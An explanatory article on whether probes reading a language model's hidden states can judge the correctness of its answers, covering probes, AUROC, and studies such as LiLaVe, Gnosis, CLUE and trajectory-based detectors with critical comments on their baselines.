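# Can a language model's internal states verify its own answers?

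## What it would mean to check an answer from inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Between reading a question and producing the first word of an answer, it computes many intermediate vectors, long lists of numbers that users never see but that anyone running the model can record. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tried to tell right answers from wrong ones by examining these vectors. If that works, a person could check an answer without looking it up, running a test or consulting a second model. This would be useful because a model's wrong answers read as smoothly as its correct ones.

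### From tokens to an answer

The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a way that most later work has adopted. On their account a layer never replaces a token's vector. It computes an update and adds it:

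$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + \text{update}^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the vector after $\ell$ layers. The running total is the *residual stream*, and its value at one token and one layer is a *hidden state*. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that each update has two parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Layers pass information to later layers only through the residual stream.

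The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, so a 100-token answer produces 3,200 hidden states, or about 13 million numbers. Most methods read only a small part of this, often the hidden state of the last token. Each hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so only the last token's can contain information about the whole text.

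After the final layer, a matrix converts the last token's hidden state into one score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The model picks a token based on these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

When a question has only two possible answers, such as YES and NO, the difference between their logits is the *logit margin*. If the margin is the YES logit minus the NO logit, a model that picks the likelier answer will answer YES when the margin is positive and NO when it is negative. The size of the margin can carry information that the printed answer lacks. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered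 YES every time, so it was right on only half of them. But its margin was usually larger for the valid conclusions, so the margin separated them from the invalid ones fairly well.

The final hidden state determines the logits, the logits determine the margin, and the margin determines the forced answer. Each step can lose information but cannot add any, so hidden states hold at least as much information about correctness as the output scores computed from them. Experiments are needed to show how much more they hold and whether a simple method can extract it.

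### How a linear probe works

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and predicts some property of the text. The usual kind is linear:

$$\text{score} = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b)$$

The vector $w$ holds one weight for each number in the hidden state $h$, and $b$ is a constant. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives $w \cdot h$. The sigmoid function converts $w \cdot h + b$ into a score between 0 and 1. For a toy hidden state of two numbers, $h = (1,\ 0.5)$, with weights $w = (2,\ -1)$ and $b = 0$, the total is 1.5 and the score is about 0.82. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score rises as $h$ moves in that direction.

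Training a probe means choosing $w$ and $b$ so that labelled correct cases score high and labelled wrong cases score low. The language model stays frozen. *LUMOS* (2026) uses a typical recipe. It pairs each question with one correct answer and one incorrect answer, preferably a mistake that the model itself produced. It feeds in the question with each answer, records the last token's hidden state at every layer, and fits a separate probe per layer. It then keeps the layer that does best on development questions and reports that layer's scores on test questions. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses both the standard method and a simpler one, which sets $w$ to the average hidden state of the correct cases minus the average hidden state of the wrong cases.

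Probes can also read activations outside the residual stream. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) fitted a probe to the output of each attention head, the units that compute attention within a layer, using answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Many of these probes did no better than chance, but the best classified 83.3% of the validation answers correctly.

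That figure comes from choosing the best of many heads. A probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in a few hundred examples, and if the same data are used to choose the best of many probes and to test it, its score will be slightly too high. Villuri and colleagues guarded against both risks. Their logic problems had 30 different structures, and they trained on 29, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested on all 30. Each time, they chose the layer using only the training structures.

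Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed probes as a tool for studying what individual layers contribute, rather than for checking answers. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, later reviewed objections to the method, including weak baselines and results that are only correlational. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that a successful probe shows that activations contain information about a property, but does not show whether the model relies on that information.

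That gap is serious for interpretability research but matters less directly for checking answers, since a thermometer is useful whether or not the fever causes the illness. A checker does need its correlation with correctness to hold on cases nobody has labelled yet. A probe that relies on a chance pattern in its training set can fail on those cases without warning.

### Counting pairs: the AUROC

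Most papers in this field report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the fraction of pairs, each made of one correct and one wrong answer, in which the correct answer has the higher score. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers score 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

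AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Subtracting 0.3 from all five would leave it unchanged, but a rule such as "accept anything above 0.5" would then accept different answers. On the original scores, that rule classifies three of the five answers correctly, while a cut-off of 0.3 classifies four correctly. The model that always answered YES could have a margin with an AUROC of 0.887 and an accuracy of 50% because the ranking was decent but the cut-off was in the wrong place.

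A high AUROC can also make a score look more useful than it is when errors are rare. For example, a probe might, at a given cut-off, flag 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Among 1,000 answers of which 10 are wrong, it would flag 8 wrong answers and 99 right ones, so more than nine in ten flagged answers would be right.

### Truth, correctness, validity and confidence

Much of the disagreement about internal checking turns on what a score is supposed to measure. Consider this argument:

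> All birds fly; penguins are birds; so penguins fly.

The conclusion is false, but the inference is valid, because *validity* concerns only the link between premises and conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are also true. The penguin argument is unsound because its first premise is false. Logic teachers illustrate this distinction with deliberately silly arguments, such as the one in Pryor's *Vocabulary Describing Arguments* that begins "All cats are reptiles."

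The *truth* of a statement doesn't depend on the text around it, but the *correctness* of an answer depends on the task. "Penguins fly" is always false, so the correct answer is NO if someone asks whether penguins fly, but YES if someone asks whether the statement follows from premises that imply it. A probe that responds to the statement's falsehood, or to its *plausibility* (how believable it sounds), would therefore help on the first task and mislead on the second.

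Correctness also depends on how the grader compares answers. If the reference answer is "10 cents", a grader that compares meanings will accept "$0.10", but one that requires an exact match will not. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of ways to measure a model's uncertainty, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out that papers often compare their results without stating which kind of grader they used.

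*Confidence* is the model's own estimate that its answer is right, which researchers may read from the output probabilities or get by asking the model for a figure. In the penguin case, the inference is equally valid whether the model puts 99% or 55% on YES. Confidence is well calibrated when it matches the model's accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Liang and colleagues also distinguish confidence from uncertainty, by which they mean the spread of the model's predictions. A model can be confident and consistent but still wrong, since twenty sampled answers may all make the same mistake.

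### What counts as an outside check

An internal score competes with checks that never touch the model's hidden states.

- A *reference answer* is a solution already known to be right, against which a person or a program compares the model's answer.
- A *test run* executes code that the model has written and compares the results with the expected ones.
- A *proof checker* is a program that goes through a formal proof and accepts it only if every step obeys the rules of the logic.
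- A *reward model* is a network that someone has trained to assign a score to an answer or to a step of reasoning, usually from the text alone.
- An *LLM judge* is a language model that receives the answer as text, with instructions to assess it.

People can also grade answers, though this costs money. Li and colleagues graded answers mainly with two fine-tuned judge models, which slightly overrated truthfulness compared with human ratings. Tests also miss cases, so an internal score can be useful without being perfect.

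The two camps differ in what the checker takes as input. *HSRM* (2026) describes a 2-million-parameter verifier that serves as a reward model but uses the generator's hidden states, sampled at the boundaries between reasoning steps, so its output is an internal score.

Most internal scores also depend on earlier outside checks. Training a probe requires many labeled answers, and the labels generally come from reference answers or a judge. The trained probe can then score new answers without an outside check, but any errors in the labels carry over to it.

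### Three strengths of the claim

"A model's internals can verify its answers" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

1. **Decodability.** A probe can separate correct from incorrect answers using hidden states, clearly better than chance, on cases like those it was trained on.
2. **Added information.** Hidden states predict correctness better than an *output-only baseline*, meaning a predictor that sees the question, the answer text or the output probabilities but no hidden states.
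3. **Reliability.** The internal score stays accurate enough on new material to replace an outside check.

Decodability is the easiest to show. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), linear probes predicted whether a model's final answer would be right, reaching an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of its written reasoning. But by that point the text may already show whether the answer is right. A probe could also reach a high AUROC by detecting that a question is easy, which a person might be able to tell from reading the question. Without a baseline that uses only the model's output, we can't tell whether reading its internal states improved the prediction.

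When researchers include a baseline, the gains over it vary. In the logic experiment by Villuri and colleagues, the probe reached 0.964, against 0.887 for the logit margin. Liang and colleagues found an overall gain they call "real but small" when they added hidden-state features to a classifier that already used features from output probabilities and 20 sampled answers. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the AUROC rose from 0.929 to 0.965 on PopQA (factual questions), from 0.884 to 0.908 on TriviaQA (trivia questions), and from 0.803 to 0.807 on MMLU (multiple-choice questions).

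Reliability is a harder standard because it requires a probe to work on unfamiliar material. Liu and colleagues trained a probe on TruthfulQA, the misconception questions that Li and colleagues had used. It classified 82% of held-out TruthfulQA answers correctly, but its accuracy on eight other datasets averaged 54%, compared with 50% for random guessing and 63% for asking the model whether the answer was right. Their later probes, trained on many datasets at once, reached around 70% on unfamiliar tasks. This is evidence that the signal carries over to new tasks to some extent, but the probes are still far too inaccurate to replace looking up the answer.

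Decoding correctness from a model's hidden states does not show that they add information beyond the output, or that the probe is reliable across different kinds of problems. A probe can add information without being reliable, since it can predict correctness better than the output probabilities on one family of problems and fail on the next. An internal score might also be reliable everywhere but add nothing to the output probabilities, in which case there would be no need to record hidden states.

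## The case for reading correctness from hidden states

Supporters of internal checking argue that a model computes much more than it writes. If two answers nearly tied, or a late step of a solution fitted badly with an early one, the text may not show it, but the hidden states may still differ from those of a solution that went smoothly. *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue against LLM judges, which work from the text, and confidence scores, which work from the output probabilities. It describes the text and the probabilities as partial projections of the hidden states. Early layers stay close to the wording and late layers approach the output probabilities, so a checker that reads all the layers has both kinds of evidence.

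Reading hidden states also takes little extra computation, because the model has already computed them by the time it finishes an answer, and a small program can read them. A reward model or LLM judge must process the question and answer from the start. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) timed their reader, Gnosis, at about 25 milliseconds per answer, while a reward model with 8 billion parameters took about 2.5 seconds on answers of up to 24,000 tokens. For the largest model they studied, generating the training answers and training the reader cost about $25 in rented computing.

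In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, that large models could often estimate the probability that their own answers were true. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small network on hidden states to classify statements as true or false. The same year, Li and colleagues fitted probes to attention heads. When they shifted the activations of the heads with the most accurate probes while the model was writing, its answers became more truthful. This early work mostly concerned short answers and single statements, while the methods of 2025 deal with long written solutions, in which a model may produce thousands of tokens before it settles on an answer.

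### Stopping once an answer is right

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. They often reach an answer, doubt it and start again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether hidden states already show that such an intermediate answer is correct. They used six open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, three sets of maths problems (GSM8K for grade-school level, MATH and AIME for competitions) and a set of logic puzzles called KnowLogic. Their procedure had four steps:

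1. They cut each chain of reasoning at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", and merged the pieces so that each contained one intermediate answer.
2. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, extracted that answer and compared it with the true one. This gave the label.
3. They recorded the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each piece.
4. They trained a small network to predict the label from this hidden state. In 15 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, the version they selected was simply a linear probe.

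On the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Llama, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on KnowLogic. Their scores were fairly well calibrated. In 21 of the 24 combinations, the average gap between the predicted and actual share of correct answers was 0.10 or less.

Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to end the reasoning early, taking the first intermediate answer that scored above a threshold as final. With a threshold of 0.9, the model's accuracy on MATH stayed at 88.6% and it wrote 19% fewer tokens. With a threshold of 0.85, it wrote about 24% fewer and accuracy fell to 88.2%. They conclude that the model's hidden states contain information about correctness that the model doesn't use efficiently, since it keeps writing after reaching an answer that scores above the threshold.

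The comparison behind this result is weaker than it looks. The alternative rule stopped the model after the same number of intermediate answers on every problem, without adjusting for difficulty. With similar compute, it reached about 82.5% accuracy, against 87.4% for the probe. A rule that stopped when the model gave the same answer twice, or one that only detected easy problems, might have saved as much compute. The paper tests neither, and it has no baseline that uses the text or the token probabilities.

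The hidden states showed signs of whether an intermediate answer would be correct before the model had written it. In a separate test on MATH, a probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning and peaked at 79% near the end. About 77% of the intermediate answers in the training data were correct, so a rule that always predicted "correct" might be nearly as accurate. The probe's AUROC is better evidence, because it also rose towards the end of the piece, while such a rule would score only 0.5.

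Moving a probe to new problems hurt its probabilities more than its ranking of answers. The probe trained on MATH still had an AUROC of 0.76 on AIME, compared with 0.80 for a probe trained on AIME, but its calibration gap was 0.28. A stopping rule with a fixed threshold depends on those probabilities, so the threshold would need resetting for each new kind of problem. The ranking could also fail between maths and logic, as when the GSM8K probe had an AUROC of only 0.56 on KnowLogic.

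### Replacing a second model

Many systems score finished solutions with a reward model that is often as large as the model that wrote them. In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) built LiLaVe, a substitute that needs less compute. For each benchmark, they had Llama 3.1 8B solve 1,000 training problems at five levels of randomness, and a program compared the final answer in each of the 5,000 solutions with the reference. They trained a set of decision trees to predict correctness from a single hidden state, its layer and its position. To score a new solution, LiLaVe rates 80 hidden states, from five layers at each of the last 16 tokens, and averages the ratings.

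They compared it with the summed log-probabilities of the last tokens, with the model's own rating of its confidence from 1 to 10, and with two reward models of 8 billion parameters. The reward models differed in which model had generated their training data. The AUROCs were:

| Benchmark | LiLaVe | Token probabilities | Self-rating | Reward model (Mistral data) | Reward model (DeepSeek data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
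| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| GSM-Symbolic-p2 (harder) | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Linear equations | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| MATH500 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

LiLaVe beat the token probabilities on every benchmark, even though Piotrowski and colleagues chose the number of final tokens that suited this baseline best on each one. On linear equations, the model was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident in the last few tokens. LiLaVe still reached 0.93 there, so it was measuring more than that confidence. However, LiLaVe was trained on 5,000 labelled solutions, while the baseline was a plain sum with no training. A classifier trained on many features of the output would be a fairer comparison, but the paper does not include one.

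The better of the two reward models beat LiLaVe on three of the five benchmarks, but its training set had more than 250,000 examples. LiLaVe scored 1,319 solutions in about 3.4 seconds on a laptop, while a reward model took nearly 20 minutes on a graphics processor. The laptop time excludes recording the hidden states. When the time to write the solutions is included, the whole process is at most twice as fast with LiLaVe.

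Gnosis reads much more of the model, taking the final layer's hidden state at every token and the *attention maps*, which record how much each token drew on each earlier one. Because answers vary in length, it compresses the sequence of hidden states into 192 slots and each attention map into a 256-by-256 grid. One small network summarises the hidden states, a second summarises the attention grids, and a third turns the two summaries into a probability that the answer is correct. Together, the three networks have about 5 million parameters.

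Ghasemabadi and Niu trained a separate reader, called Gnosis, for each language model, using about 14,000 competition problems with two solutions each and 40,000 trivia questions. They labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. They tested the readers on recent maths contests, new trivia questions and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in 14 fields that was not used in training. For Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model, Gnosis reached an AUROC of 0.95 on maths, 0.87 on trivia and 0.80 on MMLU-Pro. Skywork, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, reached 0.90, 0.84 and 0.76. A probe based on the method of Zhang and colleagues, which read only the final answer token, reached 0.86, 0.71 and 0.69.

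The gap between Gnosis and the single-token probe supports the claim that evidence of correctness is spread over the whole answer. How the reader combines the tokens also matters. With hidden states alone, the full design scored 0.92, while averaging all the tokens and passing the result to a small network scored 0.82. Attention maps alone also scored 0.92 on maths but did worse than hidden states on trivia.

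Gnosis's best-known comparison is with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a proprietary Google model from 2025. The prompt told Gemini to act as an objective expert, gave it the question and the proposed answer, and asked for a correctness score between 0 and 1. Gemini wrote a short analysis before the score. The prompt contained no reference answer and did not tell Gemini to solve the problem itself first. The AUROCs for two of the models under test show how much the outcome varied:

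| Task | Qwen3 4B-Instruct: Gnosis | Qwen3 4B-Instruct: Gemini | gpt-oss-20B: Gnosis | gpt-oss-20B: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths contests | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

On average across models, Gnosis was ahead in all three areas. But on gpt-oss-20B, the largest model, Gemini ranked answers better in maths and on MMLU-Pro. Gemini also did better on Qwen3 1.7B's trivia answers, scoring 0.90 against Gnosis's 0.87. So a tiny reader can compete with a large judge that gets one simple prompt. A judge with a better prompt, several attempts or a calculator might do better, but the study did not test these.

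The 25-millisecond figure appears to cover Gnosis's own networks but not the work of recording and shrinking the attention maps. Each map for a 12,000-token answer can have up to 144 million entries, and common fast implementations of attention don't store them.

### Choosing among several answers

If a model writes several solutions to one problem, an internal score can help choose among them. Majority voting, a common method that needs no checker, takes the most frequent final answer. Piotrowski and colleagues weighted each vote by its LiLaVe score, which matched or beat plain voting on all four datasets, although the gains on two were small. Taking only the highest-scoring solution worked less well, and it fell behind plain voting on some datasets as the number of solutions grew. More solutions increase the chance that a wrong one scores highly.

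LiLaVe also helped decide when a model should revise its work. When the researchers told the model that every solution contained mistakes, whether or not it did, and asked for a new one, accuracy fell by 15 to 30 percentage points. When they did this only for solutions that LiLaVe scored low, accuracy rose clearly on two datasets and slightly on the other two. These gains are somewhat optimistic because they use the score threshold that worked best on each dataset.

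CLUE has no trained classifier at all. It compares a new solution with stored averages of past successes and failures. For each solution, it takes the hidden states of every layer at the end of the reasoning and subtracts those at the start. The subtraction is supposed to remove the influence of the question and leave the change that the reasoning produced. CLUE then averages these changes over 10,000 correct solutions and, separately, over 10,000 wrong ones. The distance between a new change $A$ and one of the averages $B$ is

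$$d(A,B)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\lVert a_\ell-b_\ell\rVert$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are the vectors for layer $\ell$, and the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. CLUE accepts the solution if it lies closer to the average success than to the average failure. For example, with one layer and two numbers per vector, the average change might be $(2,1)$ for successes and $(0,3)$ for failures. A new solution with the change $(2,2)$ lies 1 away from the first and about 2.2 from the second, so CLUE would accept it.

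Liang, Li and colleagues collected CLUE's stored solutions from older AIME problems and the harder part of MATH, and labelled them with a rule-based program. CLUE correctly classified 80.9% of the solutions that Nemotron, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, wrote for AIME 2024. GPT-4o correctly judged 58.6% of them when it saw only the final part, and 47.5% when it also saw the reasoning. CLUE's 81.1% on solutions from the stronger Polaris-4B is weaker evidence, because about 79% of them were correct and accepting every solution would have scored almost the same.

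CLUE's more impressive result comes from ranking solutions. Nemotron wrote 64 solutions for each AIME 2024 problem, and a majority vote over all of them got 17 of the 30 problems right (56.7%). A vote among the 16 solutions whose hidden states were closest to the success average got 21 right (70.0%). DeepConf, which ranks solutions by the model's output confidence, stayed at 56.7%. On DeepSeek-8B, a stronger model, CLUE and DeepConf both reached 93.3%, which suggests that hidden states help most when a model's confidence is a poor guide to correctness.

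The evidence outside mathematics is weaker. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, CLUE's voting raised Polaris-4B's accuracy from 56.6% to 59.6%, but the solution CLUE ranked highest was right only 52.5% of the time, compared with 55.2% for a randomly chosen one. On WebInstruct-verified, which covers subjects from physics to law, CLUE classified 60.4% of Nemotron's solutions correctly, against 54.0% for GPT-4o. The paper lists 1,263 and 2,737 solutions for this test, apparently the correct and incorrect ones. If so, a checker that labeled every solution incorrect would have scored 68%.

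The published version, *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), makes narrower claims than the 2025 abstract. The abstract described correctness as a "geometrically separable signature" in the hidden states, while the published version describes measurable geometric differences and limits the method to tasks with a reliable way to tell success from failure. Both report the same main result, a rise from 56.7% to 70.0%.

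### Unfinished answers and answers from other models

Gnosis learned only from complete answers, but it also works on partial ones. On maths problems, it came close to its full accuracy after 40% of the answer, and by then it did as well as the Skywork reward model and the single-token probe did on complete solutions. A system could use these early scores to abandon a failing attempt or pass the problem to a stronger model. But an answer's final length isn't known while the model is still writing, so the system would have to decide when to act based on the number of tokens or the score itself.

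Another approach is to score each step of the reasoning, which could show where a solution went wrong. HSRM and ReProbe both do this from hidden states, and ReProbe trains a small transformer to do it. Labels are harder to obtain for steps than for final answers, because a reference answer shows whether the final result is right but gives little information about the intermediate steps. Later steps also inherit earlier mistakes, so a step-level scorer needs a check that it responds to errors rather than to a step's position.

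Ghasemabadi and Niu tested whether a reader trained on a small model could check answers from larger models in the same family. They trained Gnosis on Qwen3 1.7B and applied it, without further training, to answers from Qwen3 4B-Thinking. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 on maths, 0.86 on trivia and 0.81 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.96, 0.89 and 0.82 for a reader trained on the 4B model itself. On trivia and MMLU-Pro answers from the 8B model, the 1.7B reader scored within about 0.02 of a reader trained on the 8B model. Transfer worked best between models that write in a similar style, and the researchers say that Gnosis cannot serve as a general judge for unrelated models.

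The paper does not make clear whether the borrowed reader took the larger model's hidden states as input or whether the 1.7B model reread the larger model's text. If the small model reread the text, the result shows that a small model's internal states can be used to judge text well, but it is not evidence about information hidden inside the larger model.

Piotrowski and colleagues ran a clear version of the rereading test. They gave solutions by Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, to Llama and scored them from Llama's hidden states. The AUROCs were close to those from Phi's own hidden states: 0.83 in both cases on GSM8K, 0.91 against 0.93 on MATH500, and 0.83 against 0.79 on GSM-Symbolic, where Llama did better. Liang, Li and colleagues found that Nemotron's hidden states could help rank solutions by DeepSeek-7B, raising its AIME 2024 score from 76.7% to 80.0%, a gain of one problem.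 These results are useful to anyone who wants a checker that takes little compute, but they weaken the argument at the start of this section, because if another model's hidden states do nearly as well, much of the signal must be recoverable from the written solution.

### Length, difficulty and answer format

A reader of hidden states might predict correctness from the length of an answer rather than the quality of its reasoning. Reasoning models often write more when they struggle, so wrong answers may be longer. None of the four papers reports how well length alone would predict correctness. Gnosis compresses every answer into 192 slots, but this blurs a 12,000-token answer more than a 2,000-token one, so some information about length can remain. CLUE subtracts the hidden states at the start of the reasoning from those at the end, and the difference might also depend on how many tokens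 lie between them. Liang, Li and colleagues used different limits on length, but they do not compare correct and wrong solutions of equal length.

Difficulty is an equally serious problem. Gnosis's maths test combines several contests, and a reader that could tell an easy contest from a hard one would score above 0.5 without examining any solution. CLUE's stored successes probably come from easier problems than its stored failures, because the researchers drew both at random from a shared pool instead of matching them by problem. LiLaVe may also be picking up difficulty, since it predicted correctness better than chance from the first few tokens, particularly on MATH. *No Answer Needed* (2025) reports a similar signal before the model writes anything.

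The experiments on choosing among answers best address this objection. CLUE chose among 64 Nemotron solutions to the same question, so the question's difficulty cannot explain why it picked better ones. The same applies to LiLaVe's weighted votes. Zhang and colleagues and Ghasemabadi and Niu report no test of ranking solutions to a single question, although the Gnosis training set contains two solutions to each maths problem, so Gnosis trained on some examples where only the solution differs.

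These studies partly control for the format of the answer. Ghasemabadi and Niu removed answers that had no valid final result, so Gnosis could not score well just by noticing that an answer was missing. Such answers were sometimes common, making up 36% of Qwen3 8B's attempts at the maths contests. Each of Zhang and colleagues' pieces contained an answer, which prevents the same shortcut. LiLaVe is more vulnerable to the effects of format because it reads the last 16 tokens, where the model prints its result. If the grading program marks a correct result wrong because of its notation, LiLaVe can learn to recognise the notation. CLUE needs a marker for the end of the reasoning, but a solution that runs out of tokens never reaches one, and the 2025 paper does not explain how it treats such solutions.

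## The case that sound reasoning has a recognisable internal structure

A probe that reads one hidden state can predict correctness well just by detecting an easy question, a familiar topic or a style of notation. Some researchers therefore study how the whole computation unfolds instead. They hypothesise that a model processes sound reasoning differently from unsound reasoning, whatever the subject. They look for the difference in how hidden states change, in the pattern of attention between tokens, or in the components that produce each step of a solution.

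If sound reasoning has a recognisable internal structure, a detector based on that structure should carry over to new subjects better than an ordinary probe. It should also keep working when right and wrong answers have the same length and style.

### Position and movement

In *The Geometry of Reasoning* (ICLR 2026), Zhou, Wang and colleagues split written deductions into steps and averaged the final layer's hidden states over each step. They treated the resulting vectors as positions along a path, and the change from one to the next as the path's velocity. They report that position follows the topic while velocity follows the logical structure. If so, an argument about birds and an argument about taxes with the same form would have distant positions but similar velocities.

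A checker could then ignore position and read only the movement. But Zhou and colleagues demonstrated the pattern on deductions built for the study, and ordinary answers are messier. Recognising an argument's form also doesn't show whether that form is valid. "All birds fly; penguins are birds; so penguins fly" has a valid form, but "all birds fly; bats fly; so bats are birds" does not. Even if each form had its own typical velocity, a checker would still have to learn which velocities belong to valid inferences.

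### Reading the changes between layers

Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, measured movement from one layer to the next, rather than from one reasoning step to the next. For token $t$ and layer $\ell$, they computed the displacement

$$d_{t,\ell} = h_{t,\ell+1} - h_{t,\ell}$$

which is simply the update that the layer adds to the residual stream.

Subtracting one layer's hidden state from the next is meant to remove information about wording. Part of a hidden state encodes which word the token is, and much of that stays the same from layer to layer. Suppose a token's hidden state is $(5, 1)$ at one layer and $(5, 2)$ at the next, where the first number identifies the word and the second represents a result the model is still computing. The displacement is $(0, 1)$, which keeps only the change in the result. A probe on the full hidden state might learn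 that "always" tends to appear in wrong answers, which is harder to learn from displacements alone.

It is not impossible, though. Each update depends on the word that the layer is processing, so displacements still contain traces of it. The displacements of one token also add up to its last hidden state minus its first:

$$\sum_{\ell} d_{t,\ell} = h_{t,\text{last}} - h_{t,\text{first}}$$

A network that can add up its inputs can therefore recover a good deal of what the subtraction was supposed to hide.

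Damirchi and colleagues first tried simple measures that need no trained network, such as the length of each displacement, how sharply the path turns and the total distance it covers. Displacement length worked best, but no measure consistently matched the model's own accuracy, even though they used the right answers to find the best rules. They then trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory of it. For a 20-token text and a 32-layer model, the LSTM processes 640 displacements, layer by layer and token by token, then outputs a probability that the answer is correct.

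The tests used multiple-choice questions. One from ARC-Challenge, a set of hard grade-school science questions, asks what happens when a meteorite impact makes a planet rotate faster. The right answer is "Planetary days will become shorter." The model reads the question with one candidate answer at a time, and the LSTM scores each reading. Damirchi and colleagues trained the LSTM on one benchmark and tested it on eight others. When the training set was ARC-Challenge and the model was Llama 3.1 8B, the LSTM averaged 79.3% on the others, against 70.5% for a linear probe on the middle layer. The LSTM's average was higher than this probe's for all eight training sets they tried.

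One score in that average looks odd. The LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge reached 96.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, although an LSTM trained on BoolQ itself reached only 85.1%. The paper does not explain how training on science questions could work better than training on the task itself. Excluding BoolQ reduces the LSTM's average lead over the probe from 8.8 points to 4.2 on the remaining seven benchmarks.

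Damirchi and colleagues also gave the same kind of LSTM the full hidden states, without subtraction. The figures are average accuracies, in percent, on the eight benchmarks left out of training:

| Training benchmark | Linear probe, one layer | LSTM, displacements | LSTM, full hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5 | 79.3 | 83.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.0 | 76.3 | 76.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1 | 76.8 | 69.9 |

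Both LSTMs beat the probe in every row, so reading many layers and tokens helps. Subtraction helped only with OpenBookQA. Damirchi and colleagues suggest this is because OpenBookQA puts a relevant fact before each question, which gives an LSTM that reads full hidden states more wording to depend on. The two LSTMs are less than a point apart when averaged over the three rows.

The idea that the path itself matters has better support. When the researchers replaced the LSTM with a network that received the same displacements but ignored their order, average accuracy on the unseen benchmarks fell by 3.6 to 6.1 points.

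### Putting some of the location back

An update may mean different things depending on the hidden state it starts from. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), a later paper from the same Adelaide institute, argues that subtracting one hidden state from another discards this context. On ARC-Challenge, a linear probe on a single hidden state picked the right answer 68.6% of the time, compared with 62.2% for a displacement reader, which uses only the difference between states.

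The probe's input, the hidden state, also contains more information about an answer's wording than the displacement reader's output does. When the researchers tried to predict a numerical summary of each answer's text, they could explain 8.6% of its variation from the hidden state but only 0.7% from the displacement reader's output. The comparison is uneven because the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the output has 256, so some of the information about wording may have been lost through compression rather than subtraction.

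Their solution is a detector with three streams:

- The *motion* stream is an LSTM that reads displacements, as in *Truth as a Trajectory*.
- The *region* stream takes the last token's hidden states at six layers, combines them and replaces the result with the nearest of 128 learned reference points. This keeps only a rough location.
- The *direction* stream records which way the hidden states of the answer's tokens point at the same six layers, but discards their size.

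A small network combines the three into one score. The researchers trained the detector on one of six benchmarks at a time and tested it on benchmarks not used in that training. Its average accuracy on these was 10 to 21 points higher than the linear probe's and 7 to 12 points higher than that of the motion stream alone. After training on ARC-Challenge, for example, it averaged 75.2%, against 64.1% for the probe and 63.2% for motion. Extra capacity does not explain the gain, since a motion reader with five times as many parameters as the full detector scored about ten points lower.

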